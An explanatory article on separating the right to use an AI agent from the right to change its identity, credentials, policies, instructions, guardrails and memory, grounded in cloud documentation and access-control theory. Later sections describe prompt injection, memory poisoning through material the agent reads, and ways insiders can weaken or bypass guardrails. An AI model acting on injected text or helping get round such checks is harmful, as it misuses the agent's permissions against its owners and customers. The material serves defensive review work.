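# Who Can Change an AI Agent's Identity and Permissions, as Distinct from Who Can Use It

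## What it means to use an agent and to change it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for instance by querying a database, sending an email or paying a customer. Like other programs on a company's systems, it runs under an account, and that account's permissions limit what it can do. The people allowed to give the agent work need not be the same people who are allowed to change its account and permissions.

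Suppose an online shop has an agent that pays refunds. A support clerk is allowed to ask it for refunds, and a policy keeps each refund under $1,000. An engineer in another department is not allowed to message the agent, but he is allowed to edit the policy. If he raises the limit to $100,000, the clerk's next request can cost the shop a hundred times as much, even though the clerk's own access has not changed.

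Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows customers how to build almost exactly this in *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for its agent-hosting service. The tutorial puts a gateway in front of a refund tool and attaches a policy that permits refunds under $1,000. The gateway checks every call, and in the tutorial's two tests it passes a request for $500 and refuses one for $2,000. The check happens outside the agent's code, so no wording of a request can raise the limit. A clerk could still ask for two refunds of $900, since the policy looks at one call at a time. Raising the limit itself requires changing the policy, which takes a different command and a different permission.

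### Identity, roles and policies

Definitions of an AI agent vary in emphasis. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, the distinguishing feature is that the system acts on decisions the model makes while it runs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that the system does this with limited human supervision.

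For access control, the important difference between agents and older software is the input. South points out that a click on a button is a clear and auditable grant of intent, whereas an agent has to work out from a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread what the user wants and how much authority the user has given it. The permissions on the agent's account therefore set some of the limits that the button used to set. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. An organisation without a good answer is likely to grant too many permissions, which makes control of the agent's account more valuable to whoever has it.

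A *principal* is any person, program or agent that an access control system can identify and grant permissions to. The clerk, the engineer and the refund agent are all principals. A *credential* is what a principal presents to prove which principal it is, such as the clerk's password or a secret key that a program sends with each call.

A *role* is an identity with its own permissions that different principals can take on when they need it. An outside auditor might take on a read-only role for an afternoon. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM is short for identity and access management) explains that a role has no password or long-term key. Whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials and, while using the role, has its permissions instead of their own.

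An *execution role* is the cloud identity an agent runs under, and the agent uses that role's permissions. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives a sample role that lets an agent fetch its own packaged code, write logs and call language models. The shop's agent would also need permission to reach the refund tool.

Two kinds of document govern such a role. A *permission policy* specifies which actions an identity may take on which resources; in the AWS sample, one clause allows the agent to call language models. A *trust policy* specifies which principals may take on the role. The sample's trust policy allows only the AgentCore service to do so, and only when it acts for one particular customer account, so the clerk cannot take on the agent's role. An engineer who may edit the trust policy could add himself to it and, if his own permission policy lets him take on the role, use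 all the agent's permissions directly.

### Data plane and control plane

Cloud providers divide operations between a *data plane* and a *control plane*, which roughly matches the difference between the clerk and the engineer. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. In a cloud service, the data plane does the service's main work, and the control plane consists of the administrative interfaces for creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a database that an administrator creates through the control plane and users query through the data plane.

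A person can have access to either plane without the other. Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions* describes Alice, who holds the Owner role over a whole subscription (an Azure billing and management unit), and Bob, who holds a data role on one storage account. Bob can read, write and delete the files in that account. Alice can perform every control-plane action in the subscription, including on Bob's storage account, but by default she cannot open his files.

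Alice's role lets her get around this default. According to Microsoft, she would have to retrieve the storage account's access keys and use them to read the files. Bob cannot use his role to gain Alice's permissions, because it contains no action that assigns roles.

AWS's agent service also separates using an agent from changing it. Calling an agent requires the InvokeAgentRuntime permission. Changing one requires a different operation, described in AWS's *UpdateAgentRuntime*. That operation belongs to the control plane, whose actions "configure, create, modify, and monitor AWS resources", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Control plane API reference* (2026). Every update request must specify the agent's code, network settings and execution role, and it may also replace the settings that control who can call the agent. One request can therefore change an agent's code while keeping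 its name, though attaching a different role requires a further permission on that role. The update operation does not require the sender to be able to call the agent.

The planes are only a rough guide. Reading and listing settings are control-plane operations, but they change nothing. Permission labels can mislead too. AWS classifies InvokeAgentRuntime as "Write", so a reviewer who searches for write permissions to find who can change an agent will also find people who can only use it. Controls on one plane do not always apply to the other. Microsoft warns that a lock against deleting a database does not stop anyone from deleting its data through queries.

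### Use rights and modification rights

Defining the two powers by their effect on the agent is therefore safer. A *use right* is permission to call an agent or give it work, which does not change its identity or policies. A *modification right* is permission to change an agent's identity, credentials, roles or policies, or the code and settings that determine what it does. The clerk holds a use right, and the engineer holds a modification right. A developer who builds and tests the agent would hold both.

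The right to change an agent often includes the power to decide who can use it, because the same document may govern both. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a single statement in the Cedar policy language allows only a user called John to process refunds, and only for amounts below $500. Anyone who can edit that statement can change the user as well as the limit. The accompanying text gives the limit as "$500 or less", but the policy would reject a refund of exactly $500, which is why a reviewer should read the policy itself rather than a summary.

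Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, divides the administration of agents among owners, sponsors and managers. Owners can edit an agent's settings, manage its credentials and appoint other owners, so they have full rights to modify it. Sponsors are business staff who answer for the agent's purpose and decide whether the organisation still needs it. Managers can request access for the agent's user account but cannot modify or delete the agent. An owner can also be a service principal, the identity that represents an application or agent in one organisation's directory, so a search for modification rights that covers only people will miss such owners.

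### Three borderline cases

**A right to remove permissions only.** Sponsors in Microsoft Entra have a nearly harmless version of this right, because they can disable an agent's identity but cannot enable it. Microsoft once said sponsors could do both. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded in September 2026 that "enabling" had been removed. With this power, a sponsor can stop the shop's refunds but cannot increase them, and a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must now ask an owner or an administrator to restore it.

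Other removals can expand what an agent can do, because some policies exist to limit permissions. In AWS, a permissions boundary limits what a role's policies can grant, and AWS's *DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary* warns that deleting a role's boundary "might increase its permissions". Azure's deny assignments block an action even where a role allows it, and Microsoft considers a role privileged if it can delete one.

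Deleting a policy can make the refund gateway either more or less restrictive. The gateway blocks any call that no policy permits, and a matching "forbid" policy overrides every "permit". If the shop has written its limit as a permit for refunds under $1,000, deleting that policy stops all refunds. If it has written a general permit and a separate forbid for refunds of $1,000 or more, deleting the forbid removes the limit. A right to remove is therefore always a modification right, and a reviewer has to record exactly what its holder can remove.

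**The right to reset a credential** is a strong modification right, even though a reset changes no policy and can look routine. Microsoft's *Design and implement app management roles* explains that an application's owner can add a credential to it and use that credential to impersonate the application, which raises the owner's privileges since the application has more permissions than the owner. Microsoft gives a similar warning about the Application Administrator role, whose holders can do the same without owning the application. If the shop's agent signs in with a key, a person who can issue a new key can go to the refund tool directly, and the request will carry only the agent's identity. The danger is much smaller if the new secret goes straight into a vault that the person who triggered the reset cannot read, because that person can then cut the agent off but cannot act as it.

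**A right to edit the agent's instructions.** Most agents run with standing instructions, a text in which the developers set out the agent's job and how to do it. The right to edit this text is a modification right, even though editing it changes no account, key or policy, because the text is one of the settings that determine what the agent does in every later task for every user. The clerk's requests are also instructions of a sort, but each applies to only one task.

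How much the editor gains depends on where the limits are enforced. If the gateway enforces the limit, a new instruction could make the agent pay $999 to anyone who asks, but not $1,000. If the limit is only written in the instructions, the editor can raise it by changing that sentence.

People with no rights over an agent can sometimes steer it through the material it reads. *Prompt injection* is text that someone puts in this material and the agent treats as instructions. Kim and colleagues call it direct when the attacker adds the text to a user's input, and indirect when the text is in a web page or document that the agent retrieves.

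An attacker of this kind has been granted neither a use right nor a modification right, but acts with whatever permissions the agent has. For the shop's agent, that means issuing refunds under $1,000, and for an agent that may edit policies, it would include editing them.

### What a list of users and permissions leaves out

In an access review, an organisation lists who has access to what and confirms or withdraws each entry. A review of the refund agent might list the clerk and her colleagues as users and, as the agent's permissions, refunds under $1,000. Both entries can be accurate, but neither mentions the engineer, who can change the refund limit whenever he likes. Anyone allowed to send an update request can also change who the users are, by replacing the settings that control who can call the agent. A list of current permissions describes one moment and omits the rules for changing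 them, so if an engineer raised the limit after one review and restored it before the next, neither review would show the change.

The choice of reviewer can make the gap harder to notice. Microsoft assigns access reviews of agents to sponsors, who know the agent's business purpose but have no technical administrative access. A sponsor can correctly judge that the shop still needs its refund agent, and that the agent still needs the refund tool, without asking who can issue the agent a new key.

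## Why the right to change access is often the larger power

Someone with the right to use an agent can get it to do only what its policy currently permits, so the clerk in the refund example can obtain only refunds under $1,000. Someone with the right to modify the policy can also obtain whatever they can make it permit. The engineer can raise the limit to $100,000, and if the same policy lists the permitted callers, he can add himself and request the refund without the clerk's help.

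A user can bring about some of the actions that the current policy lets the agent take. If a modifier, who can change the policy, can also get the agent to act, he can bring about any action allowed by any policy he is able to put in place. That includes every action the current policy allows, since he can leave it unchanged, and usually others as well.

A change to access can also remain in effect after the person who made it loses the right to make changes. When the shop withdraws the clerk's access, she can do nothing further. But if the engineer added a second account to the policy before he lost his own access, that account keeps working until somebody removes it.

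However, a right that can only reduce what the agent may do, such as an Entra sponsor's right to disable it, may be worth less to its holder than the clerk's right to use it, because the holder cannot use it to obtain a refund. A cap that the holder cannot edit also limits the power to change access. Suppose the finance department keeps a separate rule against refunds above $2,000. The engineer can still write $100,000 into his policy, but the agent will pay no more than $2,000. If the cap were $1,000, the same as the present limit, he could not increase refunds at all.

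The scope of the right matters too. An engineer who can edit the amount but not the list of callers can give the clerk more power, but he needs her cooperation to gain anything himself. Some agents already have so many permissions that someone with the right to change them could add little. If an agent may edit its own policy, anyone who can give it work may be able to have the policy changed, so the power to use the agent starts to include the power to change it.

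### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes access as a table, called the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, which is anything that can act, such as a person or a program. Each column belongs to an object, which is anything that needs protection. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects also count as objects, since one program can have rights over another.

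Part of the shop's matrix might look like this:

| | Refund agent | Refund tool | Refund log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk** | call | none | none |
| **Engineer** | owner | owner | read |
| **Refund agent** | none | refund under $1,000 | write |

The engineer cannot call the agent or pay a refund. How much power he has depends on what "owner" means, and that depends on the rules for changing the table. Lampson gives three:

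- The owner of an object may add any right over that object to any row, including the owner's own.
- A subject with "control" over another subject may remove rights from that subject's row.
- A subject that holds a right with a mark called the copy flag may copy the right to others, with or without the flag.

Under the ownership rule, the engineer can write "call" into his own row in one step and "refund under $100,000" into the agent's row in another. He could also give himself the refund right over the tool and not use the agent at all.

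The copy flag makes a right to use something partly administrative. If the clerk's "call" right carried the flag, she could let anyone in the company use the agent, though she still could not raise the limit. Lampson included the flag because without it, nobody could stop an untested program from giving its access away.

An access control list is one column of the matrix, stored with its object. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, remark that such a list only "apparently" settles who may use an object, because somebody can change the list. They compare two ways of deciding who can change it. Under self control, the list itself names the people who may edit it. This is rigid. If the one employee who can share a budget file falls ill, her manager may have no way to let a colleague see it. Under hierarchical control, each list has another list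 above it that names its editors, up to a system administrator at the top. The manager can then give the colleague access, but anyone who may edit lists at one level can also give himself access to everything below it.

Saltzer and Schroeder object to the hierarchy because nothing checks how people use the higher authority. They point out that outside computing, a manager who wants to open an employee's locked cabinet may first have to get the key from a security office, which records the request.

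### Owners, controllers and indirect modifiers

Graham and Denning developed Lampson's matrix into what may be the first complete scheme of discretionary access control, in which the people who control a resource decide who else may use it. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, set out the scheme's rules precisely. An owner may grant and delete rights over an object. A controller of a subject may only delete that subject's rights. Every subject controls itself, so it can give up its own rights. At most one other subject may control it.

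This is an early formal separation of use from administration. An object's owner need not hold "read" or "call" over it, and somebody who holds both may be unable to decide who else gets them. The controller's position resembles a sponsor's in Entra.

The scheme's rule for deleting subjects also gives some people power that the matrix does not show directly. Every ordinary subject has exactly one owner, who may delete it and then becomes the owner of everything it owned. Suppose a platform administrator owns the engineer's account but has no rights over the refund agent. If she deletes the account, she becomes the agent's owner and can grant herself any right over it.

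The engineer is a *direct modifier*, a principal that currently holds a modification right over the agent. The administrator is an *indirect modifier*, a principal that doesn't hold such a right but can obtain one through steps it is already permitted to take. A list of the agent's owners would include the engineer but not the administrator.

### Can a subject ever obtain a right it lacks?

In this example, one deletion turns an indirect modifier into a direct one. In other systems, this may take dozens of steps, some of which create new accounts or involve several people. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could find all such sequences of steps, whatever the system's rules.

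Their model consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands that change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations. The six kinds of operation are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command that lets a file's owner share it checks for "own" in the owner's cell and then enters "read" in a friend's.

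A matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that lacked it. By this definition almost every useful system is unsafe, because owners can share access to what they own. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. The proof uses Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any of these machines:

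1. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is one more right of this kind, and the subject under the head holds it.
3. Each possible move becomes a command. The command checks for a particular state and symbol, deletes both, enters the new symbol, and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject.
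4. When the head moves past the last visited cell, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible. The same construction yields one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

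Despite the theorem, the question may be answerable for a particular company's system. Harrison and colleagues say the result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because they have to work on restricted or individual cases anyway. Real computers also have finite storage, and limiting the number of objects makes the question decidable, though it can still be very hard. Without commands for creating things, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

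### Systems with an answer

Harrison and colleagues found one restricted class of systems for which an algorithm can always decide whether someone could gain a given right. In a *mono-operational* system, each command performs a single operation. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting something never helps anyone gain a new right. A command that creates an object cannot also enter rights over it, so new objects start out identical, and an existing subject could take the place of any of them in later steps. An attacker therefore needs to create at most one new subject, and the other commands the attacker needs only enter rights.

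This limits how long the shortest dangerous sequence can be. With g kinds of right, |S| subjects and |O| objects (a number that includes the subjects), it takes at most

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands to reach a matrix from which one more command leaks the right. The shop's matrix has three subjects and five objects. Counting the $100,000 refund as a sixth right, the limit is 6 × 4 × 6 + 1 = 145. For any one set of commands, an algorithm can settle the question in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. If the commands are part of the input, the problem becomes NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for all of them.

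Mono-operational systems are too simple to be of much use, as Harrison and colleagues admit. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

Li and Tripunitara show, more practically, that safety can be decided efficiently under the Graham–Denning rules. They reject what they call the myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access. The Harrison model can express systems in which nobody controls anything, but it cannot express some ordinary ownership rules as a single command, such as passing on everything that a deleted user owned.

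Their test for an existing object first checks whether the subject already has the right, and then whether any untrusted subject holds it with the copy flag. It then follows the chain of ownership from the object to its owner, to the owner's owner, and so on. If any owner in the chain is untrusted, the subject can obtain the right. The test's running time grows at most with the cube of the system's size. For a scheme that underlies most relational databases, they report a fourth-power bound.

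Here, "trusted" means only that the analyst assumes the subject will not start any change. Li and Tripunitara also correct the earlier advice to remove trusted subjects from the matrix, because others may be able to use a trusted subject as an intermediary. If a reviewer deletes the engineer from the matrix because he is trusted, the link between the platform administrator and the agent disappears. The reviewer should instead keep the engineer in the matrix and mark him as someone who will not start any change.

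### The take-grant model

In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) instead fixed the rules in advance. They warn that even simple protection rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways", which people tend to overlook when they argue informally. Their model, now known as take-grant, represents the system as a graph. Each arrow runs from a subject to something it has rights over and is labelled with those rights. Two of the rights, "take" and "grant", govern how all the others spread.

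Consider a contractor who has the take right over a build account, an automated account that packages software. The build account has the right to edit the refund agent's policy. The contractor can apply all four of the model's rules in turn:

| Rule | What it allows | What the contractor does |
|---|---|---|
| Take | A subject with "take" over X may acquire any right that X holds | Takes the edit right over the policy from the build account |
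| Create | A subject may create something new and hold any rights over it | Creates a new account, with take and grant rights over it |
| Grant | A subject with "grant" over X may give X any right that the subject holds | Gives the new account the edit right |
| Remove | A subject may drop its own rights over something | Drops its own edit right |

The contractor starts as an indirect modifier, becomes a direct modifier after the first step, and ends as an indirect modifier again. The final list of who can edit the policy includes the build account and the new account but not the contractor, who can still use either account to regain the right to edit at any time.

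Subjects can create any number of new things in this model, as they can in Harrison's, yet the safety question is easy because rights can travel against the direction of an arrow if the subjects at both ends cooperate. Suppose the contractor has a take right over the build account, and the build account needs a right that only the contractor holds. The build account creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it. The contractor takes the grant right over the new object from the build account, then uses it to grant the needed right to the object. The build account can then take that right from the object. A similar series of steps lets rights travel against a grant arrow.

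In a graph made up entirely of subjects, a subject can therefore obtain a right if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing either way, connects it to another subject that already has that right. A computer can check this in one pass through the graph, so the time grows in proportion to the graph's size. Passive objects such as files complicate the test because they cannot apply rules, but the time remains linear. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) covers the subject case.

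The test assumes that everyone on the chain will cooperate, so it describes the worst case. In the table above, the contractor needed no help. In the reverse direction, the build account has to act, and whether it would depends on who can tell it what to build. Later work on the model also covers theft, in which a right moves without its original holder's cooperation.

Take-grant's fixed rules give it no natural way to express a condition such as "only full-time engineers may receive this right". *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a Purdue doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can help find security flaws in existing systems, but only with suitable extensions. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes how Minsky and then Sandhu designed further models to find out what separates undecidable systems from those that are easy to decide.

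### Two harmless rules and one sensitive role

Companies usually give permissions to roles and then assign people to the roles. The rules for making these assignments often include conditions. ARBAC97, short for administrative role-based access control, is a well-known model of such rules. In this model, whether an administrator can assign a user to a role depends on the administrator's own role and the roles the user already has, according to *Attribute Based Administration of Role Based Access Control* (Ninglekhu and Krishnan, 2017).

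*Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (Armando and Ranise, 2010) defines two kinds of rule. A *can_assign* rule consists of an administrative role, a condition and a target role. Anyone with the administrative role may give the target role to any user who meets the condition, which lists roles the user must have or must lack. A *can_revoke* rule has no condition, so anyone with the administrative role may take the target role away from any user.

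Suppose the shop has two can_assign rules:

- A support manager may make anyone a member of support staff.
- A platform lead may make any member of support staff an agent maintainer.

Support staff can only call the refund agent, while agent maintainers can edit its policy. The first rule looks harmless because it grants only a junior role, and the second looks careful because it reserves the sensitive role for staff.

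Suppose a contractor has no role. The support manager adds him to support staff to cover a busy weekend. A month later, the platform lead needs another maintainer, sees that the contractor meets the condition, and assigns him. The contractor can now change the refund limit, even though both managers followed the rules. The condition in the second rule protects the maintainer role only as well as the first rule controls who joins support staff. If one person held both administrative roles, she could take both steps for herself, which would make her an indirect modifier.

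Armando and Ranise describe a similar case, in which human resources may make anyone full-time and a manager may make a full-time engineer a project lead. Alice, a part-time engineer, can therefore become a project lead in two steps. Under their definitions, the full-time requirement applies only at the moment of assignment, so human resources could then take away Alice's full-time role and she would still be a project lead. An auditor who found a part-time project lead would probably suspect a violation, even though every step was permitted.

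The order of changes can also affect who gets access. Gupta and Sandhu (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy*, describe a rule that gives graduate students access to room 1.02 only if they do not have access to room 2.01. Students become graduates in the system by joining a group, and that group can inherit access to 2.01 from a junior group. A student who joins the group and receives access to 1.02 before the group inherits access to 2.01 ends up with both, which the rule appears to prevent, because the system does not repeat the earlier check.

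### How hard these policies are to analyse

Armando and Ranise think it is almost impossible for a person to foresee how different administrators' actions will combine, because the actions can happen in so many orders. Automated analysis is also limited. According to Gupta and Sandhu's survey, Jha and colleagues showed that the unrestricted problem of predicting these effects for role-based policies is PSPACE-complete. Some restricted versions are NP-complete, and others have fast algorithms, such as those Stoller and colleagues gave for policies in which each rule requires at most one existing role and revocation has no conditions. They also showed that the problem becomes undecidable if roles can carry parameters of infinite types.

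Gupta and Sandhu found that the general problem is again PSPACE-complete in a newer model, which grants access according to users' attributes, some of which come from groups. For some restricted versions, they provide fast algorithms that also produce a plan, a list of the administrative requests that would give a user the attributes in question. All these classifications describe the worst case, so a tool may still analyze an ordinary company's rules quickly.

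An answer can also go out of date. Armando and Ranise note that many methods need to know the number of users and roles beforehand. If such a method finds a policy safe for 1,000 users and 150 roles, the company has to repeat the analysis when it adds a user or a role. Their own method works for any finite number of users and roles, but it puts tighter limits on conditions that require a user to lack a role. They had tested it only in preliminary experiments with a prototype.

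### What a reviewer can establish

A reviewer who reads only the current grants cannot tell who could change an agent later. The contractor with the take right and the contractor without a role can both be missing from every list of the agent's maintainers. The reviewer also needs to know the rules for changing grants and to decide which principals to trust not to use those rules.

Even then, the reviewer may be unable to get an exact answer for a large system and will have to simplify. One way is to ignore every removal and every condition that a user must lack a role, then keep adding whatever the remaining rules allow until nothing new appears. This process always ends if the set of users and roles is fixed. It finds every path that those rules permit, but it may also report impossible ones, for instance where two roles exclude each other. The reviewer could instead search for actual sequences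 up to a certain length. Every path this search finds will be real, but finding none does not rule out longer paths.

Harrison and colleagues hoped for a test like one that compiler writers use on the grammars of programming languages, where a grammar that passes is certainly unambiguous and one that fails may or may not be. They did not find an equivalent for a useful class of protection systems. In the mono-operational systems they studied, a reviewer can prove a system unsafe by listing the steps, which anyone can check, but a short proof that a system is safe probably does not exist in every case. A report that finds no indirect modifiers is therefore hard to judge unless it names the rules it covered, the simplifications it made and the principals it trusted.

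The analysis should not treat an AI agent that reads outside text as a trusted principal. Prompt injection might lead the agent to take any step its permissions allow, so the analysis has to assume it could take all of them.

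## Listing what can be changed about an agent

To find out who can change the refund agent, a reviewer first needs a list of everything about it that someone could change. The list should include anything that would affect what the agent is allowed to do or how it uses the permissions it has. For each item, the reviewer notes what a change would achieve and which system records who may make it. AWS, Microsoft Entra and GitHub grant these rights differently, so the last column below shows only where to look.

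| Item | What changing it achieves | System that records who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (the account or role the agent runs under) | Stops the agent, or makes it run with a different role's permissions | The cloud's access system or the company directory, and the service that hosts the agent |
| Credentials | Lets the holder of a new key act as the agent, or locks the agent out | The service that issues the key, and the vault or file that stores it |
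| Trust policy | Lets other principals take on the agent's role | The cloud's access system |
| Permission policies | Raises or lowers what the agent may do, such as the refund limit | The cloud's access system, including its permissions over the gateway |
| Group memberships | Gives the agent, or a person who wants to change it, every permission the group has | The directory, or the personnel system that fills the group automatically |
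| Policies on the resources the agent reaches | Can open a database or file store to the agent while its own policies stay the same | Each resource's own access settings |
| Organisation-wide limits | Frees actions that the agent's own policies allow but the limit blocked | The account that administers the whole organisation |
| Source code and container image (the packaged program that the cloud runs) | Replaces the program, including any checks written into it | The code repository, the build system and the store for finished images |
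| Instructions and settings files | Changes how the agent handles every task, and sometimes which model it uses | The repository, or the cloud service that stores the instructions |
| Tool and connector list (the programs and outside services the agent can call) | Adds or removes actions | The service that hosts the agent, and each tool's own platform for the tool's code |
| Stored memory | Changes the facts and procedures the agent relies on in later tasks | The memory store, but only for direct edits |
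| Content guardrails (filters on text entering and leaving the model) | Lets through text that the filter used to block, or blocks more | The cloud's AI service, or the organisation's central account |
| Approval rules (which actions need a person's consent) | Lets the agent act alone, or changes who can approve | The service that runs the approvals, or the repository if the rules are in a file |
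| Logging settings | Stops or redirects the record of what the agent did | The cloud's AI service and the store that holds the logs |

### Filling in the table

A real inventory needs a separate row for each object. The refund agent might have a refund tool, an order database and a connector to the email system, and different people may run each of them.

The code behind a tool needs its own row, even if the agent's tool list never changes. Suppose the refund tool is a small cloud program that receives an approved request and pays the customer. A developer who is allowed to edit the program could make it pay $5,000 on a $500 request, and the gateway would let the request through because it checks only the amount requested. In The Hacker News (2026), Eli Shparaga of the security company XM Cyber lists editing a tool's code as one of eight ways to subvert systems on Bedrock, AWS's service for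 building AI applications. Some tools give their maintainers even more power. *MalTool* (2026) points out that an installed tool can inherit the agent's access to its files, including its memory and credentials.

The connections between rows are therefore worth recording too. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, recommends noting which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools reach, and which safeguards protect high-impact actions.

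Companies already keep a similar list for ordinary software, called a software bill of materials, which names the packages inside a program. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends this list to agents, with fields for tools, memory, approvals, credentials and logs. It calls a change in what an agent can do or is permitted to do "authority drift," which can happen while the agent's model and code stay the same. To test whether their inventory would reveal drift, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the descriptions of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program found all 33 and classified each correctly.

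All of those changes were to fields already in the inventory, so the test could not show what happens when nobody declares a tool. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that incomplete entries can hide risk, and they let a reviewer mark a field "unknown", which is more honest than leaving it out. However, none of their ten groups of fields is devoted to who may change the others, so a reviewer who starts from their inventory has to add a column for that.

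Roy Katmor, head of the identity company Orchid, proposes a shorter list in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026): owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority, and behaviour while running. This list would suit a company sorting through hundreds of agents, but it has no separate entry for memory, guardrails or logging settings.

### Where to stop

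Every system in the table's last column has administrators, and someone else can usually appoint them. A reviewer who follows this chain of appointments without a limit will never finish.

The cloud account is the smallest practical boundary for the list. It contains the agent's role and policies and often most of the resources the agent reaches. One team usually runs it, so a reviewer with read access can examine everything there and repeat the review every few months.

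The result can be misleading, though, if the reviewer looks only at the shop's account. A company can impose a guardrail on all its AWS accounts from a central management account, and the other accounts cannot modify it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. The reviewer might then report that nobody can weaken the guardrail, although the management account's administrators can. The company directory and the code repository may also be outside the shop's account.

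**The whole organisation** is a boundary that includes those administrators and the people who run the directory, the repository and the build system. It matters most in companies that follow South's advice to leave access decisions to a central identity system, since that system's administrators may be able to modify every agent. The drawback is that reviewing it takes a lot of work. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one. The reviewer also needs help from departments that have no interest in the refund agent.

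**The vendor's own administrators** can change an agent without appearing in any of the customer's records. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and admitted that someone had got around its review process for changes to Grok's instructions. A customer's list of its own staff with rights over Grok would not have included that person. Customers can rarely inspect the permissions of a vendor's staff and cannot withdraw them.

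For most internal agents, the organisation is the best place to stop, because it is the widest boundary within which the company can both find who holds modification rights and revoke them. The inventory should still list the vendor and the reason for trusting it. If the vendor writes the agent's instructions or stores its memory, the reviewer should also ask how many of the vendor's staff can edit them, who approves edits and whether customers are told. The cloud account is a reasonable boundary for quick checks between full reviews.

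### Guardrails

Identity teams often leave agents out of access reviews because companies designed those reviews for people and service accounts, according to *AI in AWS* by Sonrai Security, which sells software for controlling such access. Even a team that reviews an agent's role may leave out the agent's guardrails, since these filter text and don't grant permissions.

A guardrail nevertheless affects what the agent does with its permissions. Suppose the shop uses one to remove card numbers from the agent's replies. If an engineer loosens it, customers' card details may start to appear in messages, even though the agent's role and policies have not changed since the last review. Shparaga notes that on Bedrock, one permission lets someone weaken a guardrail and another lets them delete it. Weakening or deleting the guardrail would not affect the gateway's refund limit.

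The rule requiring an agent to use a guardrail needs its own row. Sonrai explains that an AWS customer can require a particular guardrail on every call to a model. Someone who can edit that requirement may therefore be able to turn off the protection without editing the guardrail itself.

An agent's code can also affect what a guardrail checks. Under AWS's "selective" setting, the calling program tags the text to be checked, so a developer who can edit the agent's code can exempt text by leaving it untagged. The "comprehensive" setting ignores the tags and checks everything.

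### Memory

Many agents save information from one session, such as a customer's preferences, and use it in later ones. The permissions on the memory store show who can edit this information directly, but the agent also edits it, and what it saves depends on what it reads.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways an agent comes to save something to its memory. It may do so because a piece of text tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep relevant information. It may also save a summary when a conversation grows too long, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Dash and colleagues consider stored procedures an especially serious target, because the agent follows their steps directly. Typically, nothing checks an entry after the agent decides to save it and before it is stored.

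In tests on two agents, attackers who had no access to the agent's memory and could only place text in material it would read succeeded about half the time on average. Defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection, because some false memory entries looked like ordinary facts and contained no suspicious instruction.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, expresses the process as a formula:

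Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the full record of that session, and U is the agent's procedure for updating its memory. Each memory builds on the previous one, so a false statement in a customer's email can still affect refunds many sessions later, even if the shop has deleted the email. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the injected text is in the agent's context, whereas a stored entry can act more like an edit to the agent's instructions.

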